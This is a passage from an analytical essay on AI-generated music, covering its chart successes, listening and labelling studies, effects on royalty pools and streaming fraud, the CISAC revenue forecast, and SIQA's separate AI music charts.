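Sienna Rose's creator disclosed the least. Between September and December 2025 the act released at least 45 songs, and its pictures showed first a white, red-haired singer-songwriter, then a brunette, and then a Black R&B singer. In January 2026 the streaming service Deezer said that its software had flagged many of the songs and that the company was certain Rose was AI-generated. By then Rose had more than three million monthly listeners on Spotify. RouteNote, a music distributor, puts Monet's monthly listeners in the hundreds of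 thousands. People who thought Rose was a human singer evidently enjoyed the songs, but they can't have chosen them for being made by software.

### What each chart counts

Billboard ranks songs in several ways. Digital Song Sales counts the downloads people buy in a week, with separate versions for country, R&B, gospel and other genres. Airplay charts measure how much monitored stations play each song. The Hot 100, and genre charts such as Hot Gospel Songs, combine streams, airplay and sales. Apple's iTunes chart tracks recent sales in its own store, while Spotify's Viral 50 favours songs that are spreading quickly over those with the most plays.

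Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" topped Country Digital Song Sales in November 2025 with about 3,000 sales in a week. Downloads cost about a dollar each, so those sales came to about $3,000. A small group of fans or one person with money and enough accounts could reach that total. Commentators suspected that someone had bought the position for publicity, which is possible but unproven.

The number is so low because people who pay for streaming have little reason to buy downloads. Suppose one song sells 3,000 copies and gets 50,000 streams, while another sells 500 copies and gets five million streams. The less popular song would rank far higher on the download chart. Monet's first place on R&B Digital Song Sales has the same weakness. On the all-genre version of that chart, "How Was I Supposed to Know?" peaked at 22. IngaRose's "Celebrate Me" led both the American and the global iTunes charts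 in April 2026, but had no comparable success on streaming services. It appeared in more than 300,000 TikTok videos, so the sales reflected some real interest.

Streams are better evidence because a large total is hard to reach without many listeners. Even if each listener had played Monet 100 times, 44.4 million streams would have come from 444,000 people. Bots can inflate streams too, so the total is more convincing when other evidence agrees with it.

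Airplay is one such source of evidence. A song gets onto 25 stations only if programmers at many of them decide that it won't drive listeners away, and a fan can't get it there by spending money. Some programmers may have played Monet for the novelty, and number 30 on a specialist chart is a modest success. Airplay has also become a worse guide to whether the public likes AI acts since iHeart's announcement, because its policy now keeps them off many stations.

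"Find Your Rest" has the most lasting chart record of these songs. It peaked at third on Hot Gospel Songs in November 2025 and finished 22nd on that chart's 2026 year-end list. One week of heavy downloads would be unlikely to produce that result. The song had a gospel audience, just as Monet had an R&B and gospel audience and "Walk My Walk" sold as country. Monet's Apple Music profile compares her to Keyshia Cole and other R&B singers. The acts did well by fitting into existing genres, and their chart positions don't show that their fans wanted to hear AI acts in other styles.

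### Can listeners hear the difference?

If AI music has a sound of its own, people should be able to recognise it by ear, but the most widely quoted test suggests that they cannot. Deezer (2025) commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries between 6 and 10 October 2025. Respondents heard three tracks, two generated and one human, and had to decide whether each was fully AI-generated. According to Deezer, 97 per cent failed.

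That figure is less informative than it looks. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three tracks were rock, and that the human one was from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Three rock clips cannot represent all music, and a 55-year-old recording differs from a new one in ways unrelated to AI. Deezer, which promotes its own detection software and AI labels, also did not explain how it scored the answers.

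If people had to get all three tracks right to pass, someone who tossed a coin for each would pass 12.5 per cent of the time. Only 3 per cent of the public passed. A simple bias could produce that result. People who called any track human four times in five, whatever they heard, would pass 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2 per cent of the time. The survey may therefore have measured what people assume about music more than what they can hear in it.

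A more careful experiment gave a mixed answer. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit, so the researchers did not make any of them. Each was paired with a human song from a collection assembled in 2019, before Suno existed. Some pairs were random, and in others software had matched two songs of the same genre that sounded alike. Listeners could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI, or that they couldn't tell. The researchers analysed 1,232 answers from 308 people, all of whom had correctly recognised Beethoven's Fifth Symphony as human music in a test pair and knew none of the other songs.

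When listeners picked one song from a random pair, they were right 53 per cent of the time, no better than chance. With similar pairs they were right 66 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent when the songs had lyrics. These rates exclude answers of "both", "neither" or "can't tell", all of which were wrong. When those are included, about 34 per cent of answers were correct.

The better score on similar pairs makes sense, because two similar pop songs have fewer differences unrelated to AI than a metal song and a pop song do. But the similar set had only ten pairs, and a few easy ones could have raised the score. Once the main statistical model allowed for differences between individual pairs and listeners, the advantage of similar pairs was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Listeners who judged correctly were more likely to mention the voice, the sound or technical details, such as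 a singer who seemed robotic. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about three and a half times the odds of a right answer compared with those who had played for less than one. So some listeners could hear signs of AI, at least in Suno songs posted up to February 2025.

People can also hear a difference between AI and human music and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 80.4 per cent of participants thought a calm human piece was AI, and 76.5 per cent thought its AI counterpart was human. Guessing would have given about 50 per cent for both, so these listeners heard some difference between the two pieces, but their idea of how AI sounds misled them.

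Musically trained listeners also struggle to identify AI music. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 71 people with musical training 18 short melodies written by AI, by a composer or by the two together. The listeners' guesses were only very slightly related to the true origin. If everyone judged every melody, the published statistic (χ² = 23.1) works out at about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The melodies lacked the vocals that gave some Suno songs away, so the result applies more to composition than to recordings.

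*Melody or Machine* (2025) found that songs from two generators, Riffusion and Udio, seemed more realistic to listeners than songs by people. It had people compare songs in pairs and rated each source with the Elo system, which is used in chess to turn wins and losses into scores. One company's songs can evidently vary a great deal in how human they seem. Suno songs from the paper's own dataset scored 1,014 and those from another dataset scored 902, a gap that means the higher-rated source should win about two comparisons in three.

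Software detects AI music much better than people do. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) describes five detectors trained to separate human tracks from Suno v3.5 songs. With clean audio, all five scored above 98 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed AI songs and false alarms. Suno v3.5 therefore left consistent traces in its recordings. Deezer's detector looks for similar traces, and the company says it can extend the detector to other music generators if it has examples of their output.

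Listeners cannot hear a trace that only software can find, however, so it does not give a genre its sound or create a category in Kendall Walton's sense. The listening studies mostly used songs from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since worked to remove the faults that listeners noticed. The robotic singing that helped some people in *Echoes of Humanity* recognize AI songs is probably a less reliable clue in songs made with Suno v6.

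### The same music with a different label

Being told who made a song may still affect how people hear it, even when they can't tell from the sound. Researchers can test this by playing everyone the same music and changing only what they tell listeners about who made it.

In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), Stammer, Strauss and Knees had 178 participants each rate 18 excerpts from 76 instrumental tracks made with the music generators Suno and Stable Audio. They told one group that AI had composed the tracks and another that they were film soundtracks. They told a third group that some were human and some AI, and asked them to guess which. On a scale from 1 to 5, average liking was 3.18 for "soundtracks" and 2.88 for "AI" music. The group that had to guess gave an average of 2.87, so suspicion lowered ratings about as much as the AI label did.

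The gap between "soundtracks" and "AI" is about 0.6 standard deviations across the songs' average ratings, but averaging makes the effect look bigger by removing much of the disagreement between individual listeners. When the researchers adjusted for personality, musical background and attitudes to AI, the estimated gap shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.071). People who disliked AI in general gave lower ratings in all three groups. The label may still have a modest effect, since the plausible range for the gap ran from slightly below zero to 0.43. Calling the music a soundtrack could also have raised its ratings by bringing films to mind, which a plain "human" label would not do.

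For *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) took four piano pieces by human composers, including Mozart and Ravel, and had software write a counterpart to each. The 300 participants heard all eight pieces, half labelled "Human" and half "AI", with the labels assigned at random. Listeners imagined a story 57 per cent of the time with the human label and 50 per cent with the AI label. On a six-point scale of how engaging they were, the stories averaged 3.42 with the human label and 3.23 with the AI label, a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. Whether a human or software had actually composed the piece made no detectable difference to either result.

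With songs, the effect may be smaller still. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) told 400 people in Britain and the United States that the songs they were about to hear came from either a human musician or an AI model. Each person heard three songs with Norwegian lyrics and a male or female singer. Whether they were told the creator was human or AI made no difference to how much they liked the songs, how moved they felt or how creative they thought the music was. All of these ratings were lower when the creator was described as behaving badly.

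This does not contradict Wu and Holmes, because Fleckenstein and colleagues planned their study to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between the human and AI groups and could easily have missed one of 0.17. They also chose lyrics that most of their listeners probably couldn't understand. A test with lyrics in the listeners' own language would be more useful for a songwriter like Jones, who contributes the words. Listeners might care more about who made a song if they knew it described the death of a real woman's father.

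The effect of a label may also depend on the style of music. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of this research, describes experiments in which an AI label lowered liking for classical excerpts but not consistently for electronic ones. Listeners may expect electronic music to involve machines and classical music to come from a human mind. If so, an AI label should lower liking for soul and gospel more than for techno, but Stammer and colleagues found no such differences across 15 styles.

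These experiments give Walton's view some support, because what people believe about a piece can change their response to it even when the sound is the same. The changes are small and mostly unfavourable to AI, and they may not be changes in what people hear. Someone can rate a track lower because she objects to how Suno trained its models, and several of Stammer and colleagues' participants gave reasons of that kind. Another participant thought making AI music took talent and said they appreciated it when they came across it. If more people shared that opinion, labelling a track as AI might start to raise its ratings.

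### A shared sound or a shared method

The listening research weakens the claim that AI music is a genre with its own sound. Most people cannot reliably pick out AI songs, and those who do better tend to rely on flaws that developers are trying to fix. AI songs also don't all sound alike, and how human they seem varies with the generator and the style. Stammer and colleagues asked listeners to rate how human each track seemed from 1 to 6. Suno's tracks averaged 3.64 and Stable Audio's 2.88, a very large gap of 1.4 standard deviations. Generated swing seemed much more human than generated dubstep.

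Some genres have no distinctive sound. Christian rock uses the same guitars and drums as other rock, and listeners recognise it by its lyrics and message. AI music could be a genre in that looser sense if enough people sought it out. Deezer found that 66 per cent of streaming users would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, while 40 per cent said they would skip one if they came across it. Curiosity about one song is much weaker than the loyalty that sustains a genre. If producers built a style on some fault in generated singing, as they did with the TR-808's drums, that style would be a genre within AI music, and most AI songs would not belong to it.

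A category defined by how people make the music can be valid even if listeners can't hear the difference. Someone who has never heard Dolly Parton's original of "I Will Always Love You" can't tell from Whitney Houston's recording that it is a cover, but that fact determines who gets paid. "AI music" can be an equally factual description. In Deezer's survey, 80 per cent of respondents wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated songs, and 52 per cent wanted such songs kept out of the main charts. Labels are more useful when listeners can't hear the difference, because they have no other way to find out.

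An AI award or chart is also harder to run when organisers cannot sort the entries by ear and have to rely on software and on what creators admit. Jones would be easy to place, because she has explained in interviews what she wrote and what Suno made. Sienna Rose would be harder to place, because the creator has never come forward and software that detects a generated voice cannot show whether a person wrote the words.

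## 2024 to 2026: what is known about lost work and income

Sienna Rose's three million monthly listeners on Spotify earned money for whoever made the songs. If those people would otherwise have played human R&B singers, some of that money would have gone to those singers. Critics of AI music often have losses like this in mind, and some want separate awards, charts or payment classes for AI songs so that musicians don't have to compete with software. Whether separating them would help depends on how musicians lose money.

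AI music can reduce musicians' work and income in four ways. Companies can generate music instead of paying someone to write or play it. AI songs can take part of the royalty pool, which streaming services usually divide by share of streams. New musicians can struggle to get noticed among so many releases. And fraudsters can generate songs, have bots play them and collect the royalties. Streaming services can count plays, so there is decent evidence on royalties and fraud. There is much less on lost jobs, because nobody records when an advertising agency, for example, decides not to hire a composer.

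### Commissions and session work

Composers record library music in advance, and producers pay to use it in television programmes, advertisements and online videos. Producers mostly want something suitable, quick and cheap, and few viewers care who wrote the background music in a cooking video. Generated music is a close substitute for library music, much more so than for a record by a singer with devoted fans. Session players and singers are in a similar position when songwriters hire them to record demos, which are rough recordings that show other people how a song goes.

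Job statistics are a poor guide to these losses. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, calculates that the United States lost more than 200,000 jobs in creative industries in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Nearly half of those jobs were in a sector that combines film and sound recording, but film and television alone lost more than 100,000, so they seem to account for almost all of that half. If the figures come from company payrolls, as such figures usually do, they also leave out the self-employed, including many session players and library composers.

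Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital part of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is still growing. This is suggestive, but people moving from television to social media would produce a similar pattern. He also mentions Hollywood mergers and production moving abroad. Fewer films would mean fewer scores to record even if no studio used AI.

The American Federation of Musicians has made AI a bargaining issue. Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026) describes a campaign that the union, which has more than 80,000 members, began on 20 October, just before new talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. The union wants musicians to be able to refuse the use of their recordings for training, and to receive credit and payment when labels license those recordings. These demands would do more for musicians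 who have already played on records than for those whom nobody hires. The union does not appear to have published a count of lost sessions like the one it made of cinema musicians around 1930.

Commissions are therefore probably where AI music does the most harm, and also where the evidence is weakest.

### How AI songs affect the royalty pool

The streaming service in the earlier example has a royalty pool of $1 million a month. If P is the pool and a is the share of streams that go to AI songs, the owners of human recordings receive H = (1 − a)P. The table applies this formula to three values of a.

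| AI share of streams | Human income if the pool stays at $1 million | Human income if extra subscribers raise the pool by 5% | Pool at which human income is back to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $990,000 | $1,039,500 | about $1,010,000 |
| 5% | $950,000 | $997,500 | about $1,053,000 |
| 20% | $800,000 | $840,000 | $1,250,000 |

In the second column, AI songs replace human ones. Human musicians can lose the same amount even if people play their music as much as before. Suppose subscribers keep playing 100 million human songs a month and add 25 million AI songs, perhaps as background while they sleep. AI songs then make up 20 per cent of streams, the subscription price hasn't changed, and human musicians earn $200,000 less.

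Extra subscribers can make up for this if they bring in enough money. If the pool grows by 5 per cent, human musicians are better off with AI at 1 per cent of streams, roughly break even with AI at 5 per cent, and are $160,000 short with AI at 20 per cent. Human musicians as a group gain only if the pool grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − a), where a is AI's share of streams.

I​t seems there is little sign that AI music attracts subscribers. *Global Recorded Music Revenues Top $30 Billion*, on the blog That Eric Alper, reports that paid subscriptions worldwide rose from 752 million to 837 million in 2025, but nothing connects the rise with AI songs. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November, mainly because people who had been positive about it turned negative.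 About a third of respondents were indifferent to AI music, and few such people are likely to subscribe for it.

### Deezer's figures on uploads and streams

Deezer has published the most detailed figures on AI songs. It runs detection software on the tracks that distributors deliver, and counts a track as AI only if software generated all of its audio. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement, gives the newest figures. In October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. AI tracks accounted for 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Up to 85 per cent of AI-track streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

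Earlier figures show how quickly uploads grew. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives the figure for April 2025. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* gives those for November 2025, and its *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* gives those for January 2026. The law firm Venable (2026) gives those for April 2026, which appear to come from Deezer, though Venable does not name the service.

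| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of streams | Share of AI streams that were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 20,000 | 18% | Not given | Not given |
| November 2025 | More than 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| January 2026 | About 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% | Up to 85% (in 2025) |
| April 2026 | Nearly 75,000 | 44% | Under 3% | A majority |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | Up to 85% (in 2025) |

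Headlines tend to quote AI's share of uploads, which greatly overstates the effect on musicians' income. Most AI tracks get few or no plays, so they take little or nothing from the royalty pool. The share also compares AI songs only with that day's other uploads, while listeners choose from many decades of releases. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reports that when AI tracks first passed half of daily uploads in July, Deezer also announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months.

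Even the share of streams overstates the loss on Deezer, because the company pays nothing for streams it identifies as fraudulent. If 85 per cent of AI streams are fraudulent, the rest make up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams. In the $1 million example, that would cost human musicians roughly $1,500 to $4,600 a month.

Losses may be larger on other services, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its own playlists, so its users come across fewer of them. The fraud figure is an "up to" figure, so the genuine share may be higher in some periods. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it a reason to stress both the number of AI songs and the fraud. But fraud makes AI music look less popular with real listeners, and a company that wanted only to exaggerate the threat would be unlikely to point out that AI songs had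 at most 3 per cent of streams.

### Getting noticed

A new musician could lose listeners to AI songs simply because there are so many of them. In April 2025 Deezer received about 20,000 AI tracks a day, or 18 per cent of uploads, which leaves around 91,000 other tracks a day. The same calculation gives about 97,000 in November 2025, 94,000 in January 2026 and 95,000 in April 2026. These estimates are rough, and they include tracks that used some AI or that the detection software missed. People seem to have gone on releasing about as much music as before, with AI songs added on top.

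Streaming services were already receiving about a million new songs a week in 2024, so an unknown singer had almost no chance of being found by accident even before AI songs arrived in large numbers. The number of AI songs therefore matters less than whether they take places in playlists and recommendations, where people do find music.

There is some evidence that streaming users have AI songs in their playlists without knowing it. Deezer looked at the music libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, and found that nearly 57 per cent had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In its second survey with Ipsos, again of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. If the two groups are alike, at least 31 per cent of users have an AI song in their playlists and don't know it.

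A person needs only one AI track to count towards the 57 per cent, though, even if they have 2,000 other saved songs. The finding shows that AI songs reach a lot of people, but gives little indication of how often anyone plays them. It also doesn't show that people would otherwise have saved a song by a newcomer rather than one by a star or an old favourite.

### Streaming fraud

Streaming fraud takes money from a pool shared by everyone with music on the service. A fraudster uploads songs through a distributor, opens many accounts and has bots play the songs all day. The service counts those plays and pays the fraudster a share of the pool. WIPO points out that the pool is finite, so every fraudulent payment leaves less for artists, labels and publishers.

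Generated songs make it easier for the fraudster to hide fake plays. A million plays in a week would look suspicious on one unknown song, but not if they were spread across 10,000 songs at a hundred plays each. Before text-to-song systems existed, getting 10,000 songs was expensive.

The best-known prosecution followed this pattern. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with fraud and money laundering. They alleged he had obtained more than $10 million in royalties since 2017 by using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI songs billions of times. According to the indictment, Smith had worked out in 2017 that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 streams. At half a cent a stream, they would earn $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Spread over 10,000 songs, the streams would amount to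 only 66 plays per song per day.

Fraudsters don't need AI, however. In March 2024 a Danish court convicted a man of streaming fraud over plays from 2013 to 2019, before Suno existed. Deezer's figures also suggest that most fraud involves music not made with AI. The company found that 8 per cent of all streams in its catalogue were fraudulent. If AI tracks had 1 to 3 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of those were fraudulent, they accounted for 0.9 to 2.6 of the 8 percentage points, or at most about a third of the fraud.

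The stream figures support the claim that most plays of AI tracks on Deezer were fraudulent. They don't establish Deezer's broader conclusion that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud, because a few people with large catalogues and many bots could produce most of the plays while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears.

### The CISAC forecast

Campaigners most often quote the figure that AI puts 24 per cent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. It comes from a study that CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies such as GEMA, commissioned from the consulting firm PMP Strategy. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) announced the result on 4 December 2024, and PMP Strategy's *Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual* (2024) explains the method.

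The consultants began with the roughly €10 billion that collecting societies took in for music in 2023 and projected it to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist. They split the projected total by source and estimated the share of each source's income that AI music would replace. To calculate the loss, they multiplied each source's projected income by that share and added the results.

| Source of income | Share replaced by AI in 2028 | Main reason given |
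|---|---|---|
| Digital | 30% | AI music in social media, online video, mood playlists and games |
| Television and radio | 22% | Background music, mostly in cheaper productions |
| Live and background | 22% | Music in shops, malls and restaurants |
| CD and video | 21% | AI music in video games |

The result is a loss of €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years. These figures depend on the replacement rates, which the consultants estimated from interviews and workshops rather than measuring them. They held about 50 interviews across music and film between July and September 2024, and ran workshops with collecting societies and other experts. Many of the people they asked knew the business well, but collecting societies had an interest in a high number because they were pressing governments for stronger copyright rules. PMP Strategy warns that some of its assumptions may not come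 true and does not guarantee its conclusions.

The forecast also covers less than "music creators' revenue" suggests. It counts only money that passes through collecting societies, so it omits composers' commission fees and session players' pay. It excludes voice cloning because that mostly concerns performers, and it counts only music generated entirely by software as a replacement. The consultants assumed the law would not change.

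The 24 per cent is a shortfall against what creators would collect in 2028 without AI, though people often misread it as a fall from today's income. If €4 billion is 24 per cent of that total, the total would be between €16 billion and €17 billion without AI and more than €12 billion with it. Even if the forecast came true in full, creators would still collect more in 2028 than they did in 2023, so growth in royalties since 2024 does not refute the forecast.

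Only about €0.9 billion of the expected €4 billion loss is in ordinary music streaming. Most of it is in music for videos, broadcasts, games and shops, where AI acts like Xania Monet hardly compete. PMP Strategy expected that by 2028 AI would supply 57 per cent of the music that businesses use and earn 20 per cent of ordinary streaming revenue.

### What has happened since the forecast

According to Music Week's *CISAC*, songwriters and publishers collected 7.2 per cent more in music royalties in 2024 than in 2023, and digital income rose by 10.8 per cent, reaching €5 billion for the first time.

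Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, reports that collections for all the arts rose by 11.3 per cent in 2025, to about €15.5 billion. About 52 per cent of the increase came from a single new member, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects American streaming royalties that CISAC had not previously counted. Without it, the total grew by about 5.4 per cent, less than in either of the two years before.

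Digital income from music rose by 27.9 per cent to €6.57 billion. If, as seems likely, all of the new member's money was digital, the rest of digital income grew by about 12 per cent, slightly faster than in 2024. The consultants expected AI to damage this source of income most. Income from live and background music rose by 7.7 per cent, but that figure combines concerts with music played in shops and could hide a fall in income from shops. Income from television and radio fell by about 3 per cent. Some of that fall could be due to broadcasters switching to AI-generated background music, but audiences and advertisers have been leaving broadcast television for years.

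Streaming figures allow a more direct check of the consultants' forecast for 2028. On their projected path, AI music would have had about 5 per cent of streaming revenue in 2025. Deezer reported that November that AI music made up about 0.5 per cent of its streams, and that up to 70 per cent of those were fraudulent. Deezer is a single service with unusually strict rules, and its later estimates are higher. On this evidence, though, AI music streaming was well below the forecast path at the end of 2025. The larger part of the forecast, which covers music for businesses, remains mostly untested because nobody publishes comparable figures.

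### Why a growing total can hide losses

Worldwide revenue from recorded music also rose in 2025, by 6.4 per cent to $31.7 billion, according to figures from the industry's international federation, IFPI, in AFP's *Key highlights from IFPI Global Music Report 2026*. It was the eleventh annual rise in a row, and streaming brought in nearly 70 per cent of the total. The revenue figures are not adjusted for inflation.

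Growth like this can't prove that AI music harms nobody, although some of its defenders cite it as proof. One reason is that the total measures what labels and distributors take in, which excludes library composers' commissions and session singers' fees. If a label makes a record with generated strings, its revenue stays the same while the string players get nothing.

Total streaming income can also grow while some musicians lose income. Suppose human recordings of sleep and study music have 5 per cent of streams, and so receive $50,000 from a pool of $1 million. AI songs then take 1 per cent of all streams, all of it from those recordings, and the pool grows by 6.4 per cent in the same year. Human musicians as a whole now receive about $1,053,000, 5.3 per cent more than before, but the sleep and study musicians receive $42,560, a fall of 15 per cent. The consultants expected mood playlists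 to be the most exposed part of streaming, so a loss like this is quite plausible, but Deezer does not break down its published figures by style.

Most surveys of musicians measure their use of AI rather than lost work or income. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) collects several. In Australia and New Zealand, 38 per cent of 4,274 members of the collecting society APRA AMCOS had used AI in their work in 2024. The figure was 47 per cent among 1,108 people surveyed by Finland's Teosto and 34 per cent among 1,257 surveyed by Spain's SGAE. APRA AMCOS also reported that 82 per cent of its respondents worried that AI could stop creators from making a living.

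Much of the public is worried too. In the second Deezer survey, 69 per cent of respondents thought fully generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. Such opinions matter politically, but they don't show how much anyone has lost. No large survey seems to have followed the same musicians' earnings over several years and recorded which jobs went to AI. Without such data, the evidence supports neither the claim that AI has already ruined musicians' incomes nor the claim that it has done no harm.

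### Who the newcomers are

Defenders of AI music reply that it lets people without training or money release songs. Telisha Jones is their best example, and many nominees in Los Angeles described themselves similarly. A home studio, a singer and a band cost far more than a Suno subscription, so a lack of money has very likely held back some talented people.

Most users of AI music generators probably don't plan to become recording artists. Suno had 12 million users in July 2024, who made about 860,000 tracks a day, according to PMP Strategy. Six months later, Deezer was receiving about 10,000 AI tracks a day from all generators combined, a little over 1 per cent as many. Discarded takes explain some of the difference. The rest suggests that people make songs mainly for themselves and their friends, so musicians lose little income unless those people would otherwise have listened to records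 or paid someone to write a birthday song.

Many people who use AI to make music were already musicians. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes users ranging from hobbyists to Grammy-winning producers. The music-software company LANDR found that 87 per cent of 1,241 users had used AI somewhere in their production process. A survey of 1,525 people by Moises, an app for musicians, found that 78 per cent of professionals and 60 per cent of hobbyists used AI. These companies mostly surveyed people who already used music software, so their figures are higher than those of the collecting societies. In all these surveys, "using AI" can mean anything from removing noise to generating a whole song, so the results don't show how many people gained a career they couldn't have had before.

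It is harder to say whether the newcomers create work for others, because nobody seems to have surveyed AI creators about whether they hire musicians or used to. A poet who could never have afforded a band doesn't take work from musicians by using Suno, and she may create some if her songs become popular and she pays players for a concert. But a songwriter who used to pay for demos and now generates them has taken work away. Christopher Townsend's Solomon Ray single "Find Your Rest" reached the gospel chart without a band and apparently without a hired engineer.

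Access is a good reason to let people make and release AI music, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about income, because the success of a newcomer like Jones doesn't compensate a session player or a Nashville demo singer for lost work.

### Which losses a separate category could reduce

A separate award or chart class for AI music changes who gets recognition but does not affect royalties. If a service put every AI song on its own chart and kept paying by share of streams, human musicians would receive the same amount as before. A separate payment class does affect royalties, and YouTube has just created one, as Flynn (2026) first reported on 4 December 2026 in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*. Fully generated songs will no longer receive money from the pool that YouTube Music and YouTube Premium subscribers pay into, while songs that use AI only as a production aid still will,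 according to Boles (2026) in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*. AI songs will keep their advertising revenue, according to Constantin (2026) in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*.

In the $1 million example, a rule like this gives human recordings the whole pool, whatever share of streams AI has. If AI songs did attract subscribers, human musicians would receive the money those subscribers brought in, which seems hard on the people who made the songs. Where the line between the classes falls also matters a great deal to someone like Jones. Read literally, a rule that excludes only songs made entirely by AI would leave Xania Monet's in the pool, because a person wrote the words. But detection software can't confirm that a person wrote them, so YouTube would have to take creators at their word or judge by the sound alone.

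A separate payment class for AI music can also reduce fraud by removing the financial reward. Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026) quotes YouTube's aim to "reduce the spread of low quality tracks generated by AI" and reports that the streaming service Tidal banned AI music in November. Fraudsters won't label their own songs, so such rules depend on detection. The rules also don't address fraud that uses non-AI music, which makes up the larger share.

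Labelling AI songs could help new musicians get noticed if listeners use the labels. Deezer plans a switch that removes AI songs from search results, and in its latest survey 41 per cent of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully generated music. But a chart or an awards show for AI music could make it harder for new musicians to get noticed, because it gives AI acts publicity. Jones received far more publicity than most human singers who reach number 30 on a radio chart.

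None of these categories would bring back lost commissions, because an advertising agency that wants 30 seconds of cheerful ukulele music doesn't care which prizes the track could win or whether Spotify would pay for it. Requiring advertisers and broadcasters to disclose generated music might embarrass a few into hiring composers. Otherwise, bringing back the work would take contracts that limit generated music or guarantee a minimum number of players, like those unions have negotiated for theatre orchestras.

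## January to August 2026: separate AI charts, common labels and exclusion from the main charts

Before YouTube separated AI songs for payment in December 2026, other organisations had separated them for charts. SIQA started charts for AI music in January. In July, record companies agreed on common labels for AI recordings and on principles that keep many of these recordings off official charts. Australia applied a version of those principles from the end of August. SIQA and the record companies wrote very different rules for classifying songs for charts, and they disagree about songs like Telisha Jones's.

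### How SIQA's charts work

A group of artists, technologists, designers and developers founded SIQA in 2025. On 30 January 2026 it launched two weekly charts, the Top 100 AI Songs and the Top 100 AI Covers. *Sonic Intelligence Academy Launches World’s First AI Music Charts*, an article by the music distributor Interspace Music, lists recognising AI music as a "distinct creative category" among the aims.

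Creators have to submit their songs, and reviewers check them against SIQA's rules. Creators must name the AI tools and models they used and credit the people who contributed. SIQA bars cloned or simulated voices of real public figures, living or dead, so it would have turned away "Heart on My Sleeve". *AI music now has its own “Billboard charts”* (Wieduwilt, 2026) lists streaming, video, social media and airplay as the evidence behind the rankings. Neither article explains how much each counts, so an outsider can't tell whether a song reached number 5 through streams or short videos. The charts also rank only submitted songs, so Sienna Rose could have three million monthly listeners and not appear.

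SIQA sorts the songs into three tiers, which The AI Musicpreneur's *SIQA classification framework* reproduces word for word. A song is Fully AI-Generated if software made the melody, lyrics, production and arrangement, and the person only prompted, directed and selected. It is AI-Assisted if a person filled at least one core creative role and AI filled others. SIQA's examples include a human songwriter with AI production and vocals, and a human singer with AI production. In the third tier, Human + AI Hybrid, the artist uses a clone of her own voice. Everything else in a Hybrid song may be human or generated, so a song can count as Hybrid even if software wrote all the words and music.

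### What SIQA's figures cover

In the first quarter, 828 artists made 1,551 submissions, and SIQA classed 19.2 per cent of them as Fully AI-Generated, according to a summary in The AI Musicpreneur (2026). Between 1 April and 20 August, 886 artists from 54 countries made 1,743 submissions, and 86 per cent involved meaningful human creative contribution (SIQA, 2026). Submissions fell from about 172 a week over the first quarter's nine chart weeks to about 87 a week over the 20 after that, perhaps because creators sent in a backlog of older songs when the charts opened.

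SIQA describes the data as "creator-disclosed". A reviewer can query an implausible answer, but usually can't tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a lyric. Creators have reasons to stress their own part, since they want recognition as artists and may want copyright. The sample of 1,743 tracks is also tiny and self-selected. Deezer receives that many AI tracks in about half an hour, at the rates it reported in 2026. The 86 per cent applies only to people who chose to enter a chart for AI artists, and isn't evidence of how most AI music is made.

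SIQA's first-quarter figure for the Hybrid tier, 33 per cent of submissions, looks doubtful. It would mean that a third of submissions used the artist's own cloned voice. The AI Musicpreneur defines the tier that way in one place but elsewhere describes it as equal parts human work and AI generation. If creators were unsure what "hybrid" meant, many may have picked the wrong tier.

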